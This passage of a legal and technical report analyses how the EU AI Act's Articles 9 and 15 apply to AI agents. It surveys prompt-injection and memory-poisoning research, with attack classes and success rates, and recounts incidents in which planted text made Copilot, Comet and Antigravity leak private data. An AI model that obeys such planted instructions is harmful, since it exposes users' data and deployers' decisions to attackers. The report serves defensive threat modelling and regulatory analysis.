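The first reason is strong, because Annex III is a closed list and finding a message is different from judging whether it is genuine. The second is weak for an agent that chooses what detectives read. Under the draft, a visa agent that hides documents is denied the filter because such selection has influence. The two results are consistent only because the visa entry covers any assistance in examining an application, while point 6(c) covers only evaluating the reliability of evidence. The Commission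 could consider whether search agents meet the conditions for being added to Annex III by delegated act.

Civil-society groups have criticised the Act's treatment of policing more broadly. Statewatch's director, Chris Jones, argues in *EU's secretive security AI plans need critical democratic scrutiny, says new report* that loopholes and exemptions will severely limit people's ability to know when authorities use AI against them, and to challenge it. Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) adds that the proposed regulation would let Europol collect data on people with no link to an investigation before deciding whether the data is relevant. Neither criticism is specifically about paragraph 365, but Jones's complaint closely fits evidence search, because a defendant whose case depended on a search agent's results could not find the agent in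 the public database, and even the closed section need not list it.

Police forces could now publish the purpose, type of model and sources of information of their search agents, as the Dutch entry for PolitieGPT does without exposing any investigation. They may fairly object to revealing how an agent filters messages or which attacks have worked against it, because those details could help criminals evade it, but this doesn't justify concealing that the agent exists.

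## Listing the ways an agent's environment can be used against it

The loan applicant's white text and the suspect's note exploit the same weakness in language models. A provider has to find every other input through which someone could exploit it, and record who could do so, what they would gain and what the agent might do as a result. Article 9 of the Act makes identifying foreseeable risks the first step of risk management for high-risk systems, and for an agent, much of that step is writing this list.

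### Why planted instructions work

A language model receives the provider's standing instructions, the user's request and any document it reads, such as a bank statement, as one sequence of text, and it generates its output from the whole sequence. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to rank the provider's and user's instructions above text that a tool returns. This makes the model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but nothing in the design prevents it from doing so. In an ordinary database program, by contrast, a programmer can send commands and data separately, so a customer's name never runs as a command. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, trace the weakness to the lack of any reliable mechanism for separating instructions from data.

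A provider can't train the model to disregard every instruction in a document, because some of them matter to the task. A payslip may include a note that its figures are in thousands, and a maintenance ticket may include a request for the control room to keep a line switched off until Friday. The agent must take both into account. Whether a sentence is useful information or an attack depends on who wrote it and why, and the text alone is often not enough to determine this.

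The format in which a model receives a document also affects how often it follows instructions planted there. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 real web pages containing planted instructions. The models followed the instructions in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, but in 1.1% when they received the underlying code, which shows that a passage is hidden. Part of this gap arose because the code was often too long for the model to process at all. In six runs, a model warned about the planted instruction but still followed it. The loan agent's document reader also produces plain text, so it removes the one sign that the applicant's sentence was white text on a white background.

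### Why tools and memory make it worse

A chatbot misled by planted text gives a bad answer, which a person may notice, but an agent can act on the text before anyone looks. *The Agent Clicks Approve*, a 2026 paper on browser agents, reports that text planted in a page led agents to approve access that was never mentioned in the user's task. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when it has legitimate authority and someone without that authority tricks it into using it. The loan applicant, for example, cannot write to the bank's lending records but could trick the agent into doing so.

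Each tool result also goes back into the model's input for the next step. If the loan agent misreads the first bank statement, it may never request the missing one, and every later step will rest on the mistake.

Stored memory can carry a manipulation into later sessions. The agent may copy a false statement from a document into its notes and read it weeks later, when nothing shows where the statement came from. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested this with planted memories. One type of memory software retrieved the planted entry for 90% to 95% of later questions on a closely related subject, but for 3% to 8% of questions on a distant one. A false note about an applicant is therefore most likely to resurface, and does the most damage, when the bank returns to that applicant's case.

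### Six parts of an agent's work that attackers can target

In *AI Agent Traps* (2026), Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort these attacks into six classes, according to what each one targets:

- Perception. The attacker uses the difference between what a person sees and what the software reads, for example by hiding instructions in page code or in the data of an image. A website can also detect that its visitor is an AI agent and show it a different page.
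- Reasoning. Slanted, emotional or authoritative wording pushes the agent towards a conclusion without giving it any command. This class includes content that describes a harmful request as a security exercise, so that a second model checking the agent's work lets it through.
- Memory and learning. The attacker places false documents in a knowledge base, false entries in the agent's own memory, or misleading worked examples among those it learns from while running.
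- Action. Explicit commands make the agent drop its safeguards, send out private data or start further agents that serve the attacker.
- Groups of agents. A false signal makes many similar agents act at once, as when a fabricated financial report sets off a wave of automated selling. An attacker can also split an instruction into harmless-looking pieces that only work when several agents combine them, or invent identities to outvote genuine ones.
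- The human supervisor. The manipulated agent produces output that misleads the person who approves its work, or wears them down with so many requests that they stop checking.

The classes overlap. If white text in a bank statement made the loan agent email a customer's file to a stranger, the attack would fall under both perception and action. The classes also describe which part of the agent fails, but a provider needs to know who can write to each input, so they are more useful for checking a finished threat list than for starting one. For example, a provider that has listed only hidden commands will notice that it has nothing under reasoning or the human supervisor.

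The evidence is stronger for some classes of attack than for others. Franklin and colleagues call the attacks on groups and supervisors "more theoretical", yet The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* quotes a post on X in which Franklin says that every type has documented proof-of-concept attacks. Both statements can be true, since a proof of concept can be limited. Franklin and colleagues' main evidence for attacks on supervisors is one incident report, in which hidden text made summarising tools repeat ransomware commands as if they were repair instructions.

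### What the headline percentages measured

*WASP* (2025), by Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues at Meta, tested agents on copies of the discussion site Reddit and the software development site GitLab. Several of its figures have spread widely, and a provider could easily misuse them in a risk assessment. The best known is that simple planted instructions partly took over agents in up to 86% of scenarios. That figure is for one model, OpenAI's o1, which turned away from the user's task in 72 of 84 tests but completed the attacker's goal in only 14. The other four models turned away in 23% to 51% of tests and completed the attacker's goal in less than 4%.

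Franklin and colleagues cite this figure as evidence about hidden instructions, but the attackers in WASP wrote ordinary posts and comments and could not alter the pages' code. Franklin and colleagues also cite a study of hidden page elements by Verma and Yadav, who found that planted instructions changed the summaries of 15% to 29% of pages, depending on the model.

The WASP figures are also out of date. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) reports that the original attacks no longer succeed against recent models, though strengthened versions still worked in 17% of tests on an undefended Claude Sonnet 4. Evtimov and colleagues thought the attackers failed mostly because the agents were not capable enough to complete the attackers' tasks, which they called "security through incompetence". Agents have become far more capable since, so a provider should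 not count on that protection.

The paper gives a success rate of over 80% for attacks on memory. This figure comes from *AgentPoison* (2024), by Chen, Xiang and colleagues, and matches how often the agent retrieved the planted entry (82%). The whole attack succeeded 63% of the time. The attacker needed to add entries to the agent's database and have a particular trigger phrase appear in a later request. Other attacks, such as MINJA, need less access. MINJA plants its entries through ordinary queries and succeeds 77% of the time on average, according to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025).

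*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), by Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, tested attacks in which a system opens a malicious web page and its existing agents then run the attacker's program. The success rate ranged from 58% to 90% for GPT-4o under five ways of coordinating the agents, and from 2% to 100% across all the models and coordinators in that test. The Decoder reports the 58% to 90% range as the success rate of attacks that make an agent launch a poisoned sub-agent, which the study did not measure.

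Triedman and colleagues used a page that returned a false error message, which made running a file look like the way to finish the user's task. Standard planted instructions almost never worked on the same systems. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) likewise presented malicious commands as helpful guidance for the task, placing them in comments, reviews and adverts. Franklin and colleagues report that study's success rate as over 80% across five agents. A threat list should therefore include error messages and any place where outsiders can add text to a site that the provider otherwise trusts.

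### Instructions, false content and spoofed measurements

A provider should record whether each threat involves a planted instruction, false or slanted content, or a spoofed measurement, because different defences work against each.

A planted instruction tells the agent to do something its user did not ask for. In principle, a filter can look for text that contains instructions, and the provider can test whether the agent follows them.

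False or slanted content contains no instructions, so a filter that searches for commands won't detect it. An applicant who forges an income figure, for example, wants the agent to do its normal job with the wrong number. Slanted content may even be true. A suspect could fill his phone with genuine messages that show him running errands and leave out the ones in which he sent other people on errands. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) tested agents with search results that listed invented scientific papers. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 accepted them about 95% of the time, while Claude 3.5 often noticed that the well-known papers were missing and relied on what it already knew. All three are old models, but the difference suggests that an agent needs some independent knowledge of what the evidence should look like to resist this kind of manipulation.

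Spoofing a measurement means interfering with a sensor, its connection or the data feed so that the agent receives a false reading. Franklin and colleagues mention one example, in which attackers sent navigation apps traffic data from nonexistent cars and could steer real drivers into a jam. They classify it as an attack on groups, but their framework concerns content in web pages and other digital resources and otherwise barely covers sensors. A grid provider will therefore need to add these threats to its list itself. A control-room operator may not catch them, since the operator's screen often shows the same false reading.

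False content and spoofed measurements can also mislead conventional software. The grid agent's forecasting program cannot follow an instruction hidden in a maintenance ticket, but it will produce a wrong forecast from wrong meter data. Replacing a language model with a formula therefore removes only the threat of hidden instructions.

The distinction also matters under Article 15(5) of the Act, which deals with outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. It is easier to call an agent vulnerable for following an instruction in a bank statement than for accepting a good forgery. Some attacks combine instructions with false information, and a provider should list these under both headings. In the study by Triedman and colleagues, for example, the false error message misdescribed the state of the system and included instructions for what to do next.

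### Incidents in deployed products

Researchers have demonstrated these attacks on widely used products. In a case study that Franklin and colleagues cite, Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe how a single crafted email made Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, bypass its security classifiers and send out all the privileged information it was working with. The victim did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said no customers had been affected.

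In August 2025, the browser company Brave reported a similar weakness in Perplexity's Comet, a rival browser with a built-in agent. When a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, a planted comment could make the agent look up the user's email address, fetch a one-time login code from their inbox and post both publicly. Perplexity's first fix was incomplete, and Brave found that a later one had not fully solved the problem either. The Decoder also mentions a flaw in ChatGPT that let attackers reach sensitive email data.

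In all three cases the agent could read both private data and text from strangers. The loan agent can too, because it queries a credit register and reads applicants' emails. It can also send messages.

Arslan's *AI Agent Traps: 20 Real-Life Incidents*, a page updated in September 2026 on the industry site AIMultiple, sorts incidents disclosed since June 2025 into the six classes. She concludes that attacks on agents' actions and on groups of agents, "not prompt injection", now cause most critical breaches. This contrast is misleading because many attacks on an agent's actions are prompt injections. Her finding about groups is also hard to reconcile with Franklin and colleagues' view that such attacks are still largely theoretical. The page is a useful source of cases, but a provider should check each one against the vendor's security notice before relying on it.

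An incident should stay on the threat list after the vendor fixes it, because the fix may block one route while a reworded attack or a different input still works. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for Google's security team that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

### How common planted instructions are on the web

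Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 and found planted instructions on 9,676 pages (about eight in a million) across 285 sites. They found copies from a year earlier for some of these pages, and about two-thirds of those copies already contained planted instructions.

After adding results from two other search services, Khodayari and colleagues had 15,387 planted instructions, most of them not criminal. More than half were meant to make an AI system produce nonsense, and many others were meant to stop it from reusing content or to reveal that a visitor was a bot. Only 13 were meant to extract private data. Text promoting a job candidate, the nearest equivalent to the loan applicant's trick, appeared 48 times. About 87% of the instructions were invisible to people looking at the page.

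Google found much the same in a sweep it published in April 2026: pranks, attempts to influence search results, and a few malicious cases that showed little skill. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the rise may be from a very low level.

Both studies are likely to have missed a lot. They searched for known phrases in text, so they could not find instructions in images or unfamiliar wording, and their main source leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. They also cannot show how often people plant text in bank statements, maintenance tickets or phones. The author of a web page usually does not know which agent will read it, whereas a loan applicant knows that the bank will read the statement and has money to gain. A provider whose agent reads documents from interested parties should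 not be reassured by the low figures for the web.

### Writing the list

A provider can build its threat list in five steps:

1. Follow one typical task from beginning to end and write down everything the agent reads, including tool results, error messages and stored notes.
2. For each input, name everyone who can influence it, including people who do so through someone else. An engineer may paste a stranger's email into a maintenance ticket.
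3. Ask what each of them would gain, and whether they would use an instruction, false content or a spoofed measurement.
4. List what the agent could do next with the tools and permissions it has.
5. Write down the worst result, assuming at first that no safeguard works.

The assumption in the last step makes the list look alarming, but it shows the provider what each safeguard has to stop. If the provider instead assumes that a loan officer will catch every mistake, it may overlook that the bank's software approves loans of up to €5,000 without an officer's review.

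The table applies these steps to the three agents from the earlier sections. The grid agent in the table is the version that opens and closes switches.

| Agent | Input | Who can influence it | What they gain | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan underwriting | Application form, emails, bank statements, payslips | The applicant, or an identity thief applying in someone else's name | A loan they would not otherwise get, or the victim's financial data | The bank automatically approves many bad loans, or the agent emails a victim's credit record to the thief |
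| Loan underwriting | Credit register's reply | Lenders that report to the register; anyone who breaks into it | A better record for themselves or a worse one for someone else | The bank refuses credit to people who could repay it |
| Loan underwriting | Result of the fraud check | The supplier of the service; the applicant, through the documents it reads | Acceptance of forged documents | One forgery defeats both the fraud check and the loan agent |
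| Loan underwriting | Stored notes | The applicant, through whatever the agent copies from documents | Influence over later decisions | A false statement affects the case for years and nobody can find its source |
| Grid operations | Weather reports | The forecasting company; anyone who breaks into its feed | Profit from energy trading, or disruption | Agents at several operators make the same wrong switching decision at once |
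| Grid operations | Meter and sensor readings | Customers, for their own meters; anyone with access to the devices or network | Lower bills, or sabotage | The agent misses an overload and equipment catches fire |
| Grid operations | Maintenance tickets and engineers' notes | Contractors, staff, and outsiders whose messages they copy | Concealment of poor work, or sabotage | The agent energises a line while a crew is working on it |
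| Case file | Seized messages and documents | Suspects and anyone who wrote to them | Concealment of evidence, or suspicion of someone else | Prosecutors charge an innocent person, or a guilty one escapes |
| Case file | Seized recordings | Anyone who spoke or played sound on them | A transcript that omits or changes what was said | Detectives miss a threat to a witness |
| Case file | Results of the agent's earlier searches | The authors of the items it found | Control over what it searches for next | The agent never explores a whole line of inquiry, and the summary gives no sign of it |

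Any text in the table can contain a planted instruction or false content. A meter reading normally contains only a number, but some devices also send names or error messages, and an attacker could put instructions in those. Recordings become text when the agent transcribes them. Triedman and colleagues occasionally got a system to run their program by reading the attack aloud in a video.

If the fraud check also uses a language model, the applicant's hidden sentence may mislead it too, so the check may not be an independent safeguard. The provider should trace the check's results back to the documents they are based on and list the applicant among those who can influence those results.

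The worst result does not always benefit the attacker. A contractor who edits a ticket to hide late work may only want the agent to record the job as finished, but the agent could conclude that the line is safe to switch on. The provider should therefore trace each false input to everything the agent might do with it, including actions the attacker would not have wanted.

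## What the Act requires an agent to withstand

A threat list will usually contain more than the law requires a provider to defend against. For a high-risk agent, Articles 15 and 9 of the Act mainly determine what the provider must defend against. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 9 requires a process for finding risks, reducing them and testing what remains. Neither article mentions agents or planted instructions, but Article 15 very probably covers the hidden sentence in the bank statement. It is less clear that Article 15 covers a good forgery, and it hardly covers a one-sided selection of true documents.

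### Accidents and attacks

The robustness requirement is in paragraph 4 of the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies inside it or in its environment, particularly those caused by its interaction with people or other systems. The provider must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backups and fail-safe plans.

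Paragraph 5 deals with cybersecurity. It requires resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance", where the attempts exploit system vulnerabilities. It then lists threats that the technical defences must address where appropriate:

- data poisoning, which is manipulation of the training data
- model poisoning, which is manipulation of pre-trained components
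- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks
- "model flaws", which the Act does not define.

Legal scholars differ on how to divide the two paragraphs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) divides them by cause, with unintended causes under robustness and intentional ones under cybersecurity. By that division, the applicant's hidden sentence is a cybersecurity matter, while an engineer's innocent note that the grid agent mistakes for a command is a robustness matter. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) uses "robustness" more broadly when discussing paragraph 5, to include a system's ability to keep working as intended while someone deliberately tries to subvert it. Many computer scientists also use the word that way.

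The division by cause fits the AI Act's wording better, because the Act refers to faults that "occur" and "attempts" by people. But Nolte and colleagues point out that it conflicts with the EU Cybersecurity Act, whose definition of a cyber threat includes events and circumstances as well as deliberate acts.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places AI-specific cybersecurity in Article 15(4), and *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) places the phrase "as resilient as possible" in Article 15(3). Both seem to follow the numbering of the Commission's 2021 proposal, so paragraph numbers cited in the literature need checking against the final Act.

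The choice of label affects which standard applies. Paragraph 4 requires as much resilience as possible, while paragraph 5 requires only that technical solutions be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Paragraph 4 also mentions organisational measures, such as a rule that a second loan officer checks unusual files. Nolte and colleagues note that paragraph 5 mentions only technical ones. Organisational measures presumably still count against attackers, but a provider that relied on them alone would have little support in the text.

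The label also determines whether the provider can use a shortcut through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a paper with a compliance checklist, quotes Recital 77 of the AI Act, under which a high-risk system can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act. The shortcut does not cover robustness or accuracy. The vendor of the grid agent would gain little by calling planted instructions a cybersecurity problem and relying on its existing security paperwork, because the same recital says the risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act should consider attempts to manipulate the AI, including through weaknesses specific to AI. The bank could not normally use the shortcut for an agent it built for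 itself, since the Cyber Resilience Act applies to products placed on the market.

A provider often can't tell whether a misleading sentence is an attack or an accident. So it makes sense to treat planted instructions as a cybersecurity issue, and to make sure the agent can also handle the same sentence when nobody meant any harm.

### A planted instruction, phrase by phrase

Paragraph 5 refers to "unauthorised third parties". The loan applicant is a third party because they are neither the provider nor the deployer. It is less clear whether they are "unauthorised", because the bank invited them to send the statement. If the word covers only people who have no permission to deal with the system at all, paragraph 5 would not cover the hidden sentence or most attacks on a lender, an insurer or an admissions office.

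The rest of the paragraph contradicts that reading because it lists adversarial examples, which usually arrive through the ordinary input channel, as when someone shows a doctored photograph to a face recognition system. It is better to ask what the third party has permission to do. The applicant may submit evidence but may not give the agent orders. Recital 76 supports this approach, since it refers to "malicious third parties" and does not mention authorisation.

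Insiders are harder to classify. A contractor who hides an instruction in a maintenance ticket is a third party, but an engineer employed by the grid operator may not be, because the operator is the deployer and acts through its staff. A court might still find that an employee who sabotages the agent acts on their own account. The provider's defence should not depend on the answer, because the agent receives the same ticket either way.

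*Attempts to alter use, outputs or performance.* The applicant easily meets this condition, because the score they want to change is an output. The phrase also covers instructions aimed at no particular AI system, such as the pranks that Khodayari and colleagues found on web pages, because the people who wrote them intended to change the output of any system that read the page.

*Exploiting system vulnerabilities.* The AI Act doesn't define a vulnerability, but the Cyber Resilience Act defines one broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. An agent's tendency to follow instructions in its input can be a weakness even though developers trained the language model to do this and every competing model does it too. Adversarial examples also exploit a general property of neural networks. Because the AI Act refers to system vulnerabilities, the weakness can also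 lie in how the model is connected to other tools. Even if nobody can repair the model, the provider chose to connect it to the lending records and an email tool, and that combination is a weakness of the system.

*Inputs designed to cause a mistake.* In the technical literature, an adversarial example was originally an image with small, barely noticeable changes that make a classifier apply the wrong label. A hidden sentence differs somewhat, because the agent reads it correctly and follows it. Whether following it is a mistake depends on the standard, which under the Act is usually the system's intended purpose. The bank's agent is meant to assess creditworthiness from evidence, so it makes a mistake if it leaves missed payments out of a score because the applicant told it to.

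A provider that disagrees gains little, because the words "shall include, where appropriate" introduce the list as examples, and the duty in the first sentence of that paragraph of the Act is broader. Planted text that makes the agent send out another customer's file also looks like a confidentiality attack. Gardhouse and colleagues describe such a case, in which hidden instructions on a website led Google's coding agent Antigravity to collect a user's credentials and code and send them out.

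*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with less argument, treating retrieved content that manipulates an agent into breaking a policy as the kind of attempt that Article 15 addresses. No court has ruled on the point, but the wording, the recital and the purpose all support this conclusion.

### Forgeries, slanted evidence, false readings and other agents

A forged income figure shares most features of the hidden sentence. The applicant is a third party and wants a different output. But it is doubtful that a good forgery exploits a vulnerability of the system, because it would deceive a loan officer just as easily. A workable test, though the Act does not contain it, is whether a competent person with the same material and tools would also be deceived. Suppose that a PDF shows an income of €1,200 on the page, while the invisible text layer that the document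 reader extracts gives €12,000. No officer would make that error, so the forgery exploits the system and paragraph 5 should apply. If both layers show €12,000 and the document looks genuine, an officer would be deceived too, so the forgery is an ordinary deception of the bank.

Even then, the bank has some duties under Article 15. A forged statement may contradict the credit register, and paragraph 4 requires resilience to inconsistencies in the environment. Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 4 as not covering deliberate forgeries, but an agent that can deal with accidental discrepancies between records will usually notice deliberate ones too. Article 15 separately requires accuracy, and an agent that accepts crude forgeries will not score creditworthiness accurately.

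The Act's wording fits truthful but slanted content less well. Take the suspect who leaves only harmless messages on his phone, and assume that the case-file agent is high-risk because the vendor has added a feature that ranks people by likely involvement. The suspect is trying to alter the output, but every message is true, and a detective who saw only those messages would reach the same view. The agent has therefore made no clear mistake and shown no obvious vulnerability. That could change if the wording sways the model but would not sway a person, for example if a confident tone alone moved someone down the ranking. This would be a weakness in the model, and the provider could measure it by presenting the same facts in different tones.

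How the Act applies to sensor interference depends on where the interference takes place. If someone breaks into the network that carries meter data to the grid agent, paragraph 5 applies fairly clearly, and under Recital 76 providers should take the underlying computing and communications infrastructure into account. If someone holds a heat source to a temperature sensor that the operator owns, the agent receives a false reading through a channel that works correctly. The model draws the right conclusion from that reading, so paragraph 5's phrase about inputs designed to cause a mistake fits poorly. Paragraph 4 clearly covers a broken sensor. An agent that withstands broken sensors will also withstand crude spoofing, but an attacker can choose false values that agree with each other, which broken sensors seldom produce.

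Messages from other agents can fall under either paragraph. An agent has no legal personality and so is not a "third party", which means that paragraph 5 applies only if a person or organisation is behind the attempt. It applies, for example, when an attacker has hijacked a supplier's agent. If the supplier's agent makes a mistake, paragraph 4 applies instead, because it expressly mentions interaction with other systems. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the robustness requirement could therefore extend to failures among several agents. Their example is a study of German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms learned to keep margins high at drivers' expense, although each did its own job well. It is hard to call that an error, fault or inconsistency in any one of the algorithms.

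The drafters had other systems in mind, which is clearest in the case of stored memory. The Act defines data poisoning as manipulation of the *training* data set, and the loan agent's notes are not training data. The general duty in paragraph 5 still covers an applicant who plants a false note. Paragraph 4 has a rule on feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs. An agent that rereads its own notes closely resembles this, but the rule applies only to systems that "continue to learn" after release. Nannini and colleagues count the accumulation of memory as adaptiveness after deployment, a term from the Act's definition of an AI system, but that doesn't necessarily mean an agent that keeps notes is learning.

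The table assumes that the agent is high-risk.

| Manipulation or failure | Under Article 15 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in an applicant's document | Covered | Paragraph 5: the applicant may submit evidence but not give orders |
| Instruction that makes the agent send out private data | Covered | Paragraph 5, also as a confidentiality attack |
| Instruction planted by the deployer's own employee | Arguable | The employee may not be a third party |
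| False statement planted in the agent's stored notes | Arguable | The general duty in paragraph 5 fits, but the listed data poisoning concerns training data |
| Document that software and people read differently | Covered | It exploits a weakness of the system |
| Good forgery that would also deceive a person | Arguable | There may be no system vulnerability; accuracy and paragraph 4 help a little |
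| True but one-sided evidence | Not covered, as a rule | There is no clear mistake; arguable if tone alone sways the model |
| Sensor data altered by a break-in | Covered | Paragraph 5, read with Recital 76 |
| Physical tampering with a sensor outside the system | Arguable | The channel works and only the reading is false |
| Broken sensor | Covered | Paragraph 4 |
| Message from a hijacked agent | Covered | Paragraph 5: a person is behind it |
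| Honest mistake by another agent | Covered | Paragraph 4 mentions other systems |
| Harmful joint behaviour that nobody intended | Arguable | It may not be an error or fault in any system |

### Whether Article 15 was written for classifiers

One argument that the existing text is sufficient is its breadth. Article 15(5) protects a system's "use, outputs or performance" without specifying the kind of output. Nannini and colleagues say the drafting is deliberately neutral so that legislators don't have to revise the Act for every new design. In their view, the framework already addresses the risks of agents "in principle". If a system can call tools, they argue, a technical standard that implements Article 15 must cover the system's access rights, whether or not the Act mentions tools.

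Gardhouse and colleagues agree that the wording is broad enough to cover many kinds of manipulation, but they object that the concepts suit systems with one easily checked output, such as an image classifier or a credit-scoring model. The attacks the Act lists all tamper with data, models or inputs at specific points, whereas a hijacked agent may take a series of steps that each look harmless. Measuring accuracy requires a right answer, and there may not be one when an agent has to balance different aims in allocating scarce housing assistance. The backups and fail-safe plans that the Act suggests for robustness help when a component breaks down, but they do less when an agent is working without faults towards the wrong goal.

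*Boiling the Frog* (2026), which tests agents over several turns of a task, makes the related point that agents shift the concern from single outputs to lasting action in a working environment. It goes too far in suggesting that the draft classification guidelines could make all general-purpose models high-risk, because only AI systems, not models, can be classified that way.

The loan agent shows where the criticism is right. If a hidden instruction made the agent email a stranger's credit record to the applicant, but the agent still scored the application correctly, every accuracy figure the bank had declared would remain true. A provider that measured only the final score, as it would for a classifier, would report that the system was sound.

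However, this problem concerns measurement more than coverage. Paragraph 5 plainly forbids leaving the agent open to that instruction. The criticism is stronger for slanted evidence and unintended harm, where providers have little in the text to measure against and authorities have little to enforce. Gardhouse and colleagues also object that deployers have light duties, although they choose much of an agent's access and working environment. That gap exists when a vendor sells an agent to many customers, but not when a bank builds its own.

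### How much resistance is enough

Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds for accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. It requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of each and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. Recital 74 ties the level to the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* leaves it to the provider to explain which thresholds count as appropriate. *Lost in Vagueness* describes both the definition of robustness and the rules on it as insufficiently specified, even with technical standards forthcoming.

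The phrase "as resilient as possible" sounds stricter than "appropriate", and Article 15 does not reconcile them. Read literally, "as resilient as possible" would require every defence that can be built, whatever its price. It would also favour an agent that refuses to read documents, since no document could mislead it. Article 9(4) supports a more moderate reading because it calls for an appropriate balance among the measures that fulfil the various requirements. A court would probably hold that a provider must adopt the feasible defences whose cost and side effects are proportionate to the risk.

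No known defence stops every planted instruction, so the Act can't sensibly require immunity, and one successful attack does not by itself prove a breach. But a provider that omits a defence its competitors commonly use falls short of the required level, even if nobody has attacked its agent yet. That level also rises over time as the state of the art advances. In the presentation *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity* (2025), Jugel, a policy officer at the AI Office, lists compliance with state-of-the-art practice among the requirements and adds that a high-risk system that is not cybersecure is by definition not safe.

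This makes enforcement a matter of judgement for an authority. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists several criteria that must be assessed in context rather than answered yes or no, including whether the accuracy thresholds suit the use and whether the robustness tests cover all relevant scenarios. Fines for non-compliance can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A provider is most exposed if it has no reasons for the level it chose. It also has to tell deployers what accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity they can expect, so any figure it picks for its own file is also a claim to its customers.

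The Commission's guidelines on the high-risk requirements could narrow the range, but they do not appear to have been published, even in draft, by 5 December 2026. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, lists only the drafts on classification and reporting serious incidents in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* is a policy document and cannot change what Article 15 requires. The AI Office has invited bids for technical help that includes evaluating the safety and security of agents. This work may eventually produce the benchmarks that Article 15(2) tells the Commission to encourage. Until then, providers have the text of the Act, the unfinished standards and published research on attacks to work from.

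### Risks, residual risks and thresholds fixed in advance

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the agent's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, adopt measures against them, and repeat these steps as it gets new information.

Gardhouse and colleagues use Article 9(2)(b), on reasonably foreseeable misuse, to make up for some of the weaknesses of Article 15. For planted instructions, Article 9(2)(a) is a safer basis. The loan applicant does not use the bank's agent, so cannot misuse it. The bank uses the agent as intended when it gives it the statement, so the risk arises in normal use, which Article 9(2)(a) covers. Relying on Article 9(2)(a) also avoids the argument about what Article 15 means by vulnerabilities, because a good forgery is as foreseeable as a hidden sentence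 and the provider has to consider it either way.

Article 9 is also narrower than Article 15(5) because it covers only risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Such a risk arises if a rival's false entry leads the agent to refuse a solvent applicant, or if an identity thief obtains a victim's records. But if an applicant's hidden sentence leads the bank to make a bad loan, the bank's loss alone is not such a risk. A provider that drew up its list of attacks from Article 9 alone could therefore leave out the hidden sentence, which is the attack the agent is most likely to meet.

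Article 9(3) requires a provider to address only the risks that it can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues see this as a serious limit for agents, because much of the harm agents cause emerges from interactions that nobody foresaw. The Article does not excuse a provider from addressing planted instructions just because the risk cannot be eliminated, since it covers risks that can be "mitigated or eliminated" and a provider can still reduce the damage.

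Article 9(5) requires the provider's measures to bring the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after those measures, to an acceptable level, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The provider first judges whether the level is acceptable, and an authority can review that judgement. The provider must, in this order, eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot eliminate, and inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them. A warning in the manual that documents may contain hidden instructions therefore cannot replace a feasible design change. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* calls for more guidance on these proportionality judgements and describes parallel security laws such as DORA as "risk multipliers".

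The metrics for tests before release must be "prior defined", in the wording on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, so a provider cannot run its tests and then set the target to match the result. The thresholds must be "probabilistic", which suits language models because they may resist the same sentence nine times and follow it the tenth.

A threshold for single attempts can still understate the risk from repeated ones. Suppose the bank decides that its agent may follow at most 2% of planted instructions. An identity thief who submits 50 documents, each with an independent 2% chance of success, has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. Few people would accept that risk if one success leaks a credit record, but many would if it only means that a loan officer receives one odd summary alongside the full file. The acceptable rate depends on what the agent can do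 once misled and on how often someone can try.

Some agents may fail this test. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways while it runs cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. The same reasoning applies to an agent that reads strangers' documents and has wide powers to act on them. If the provider can't get the attack success rate low enough for those powers, it must remove some of them before release.

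## Designing an agent to limit the damage

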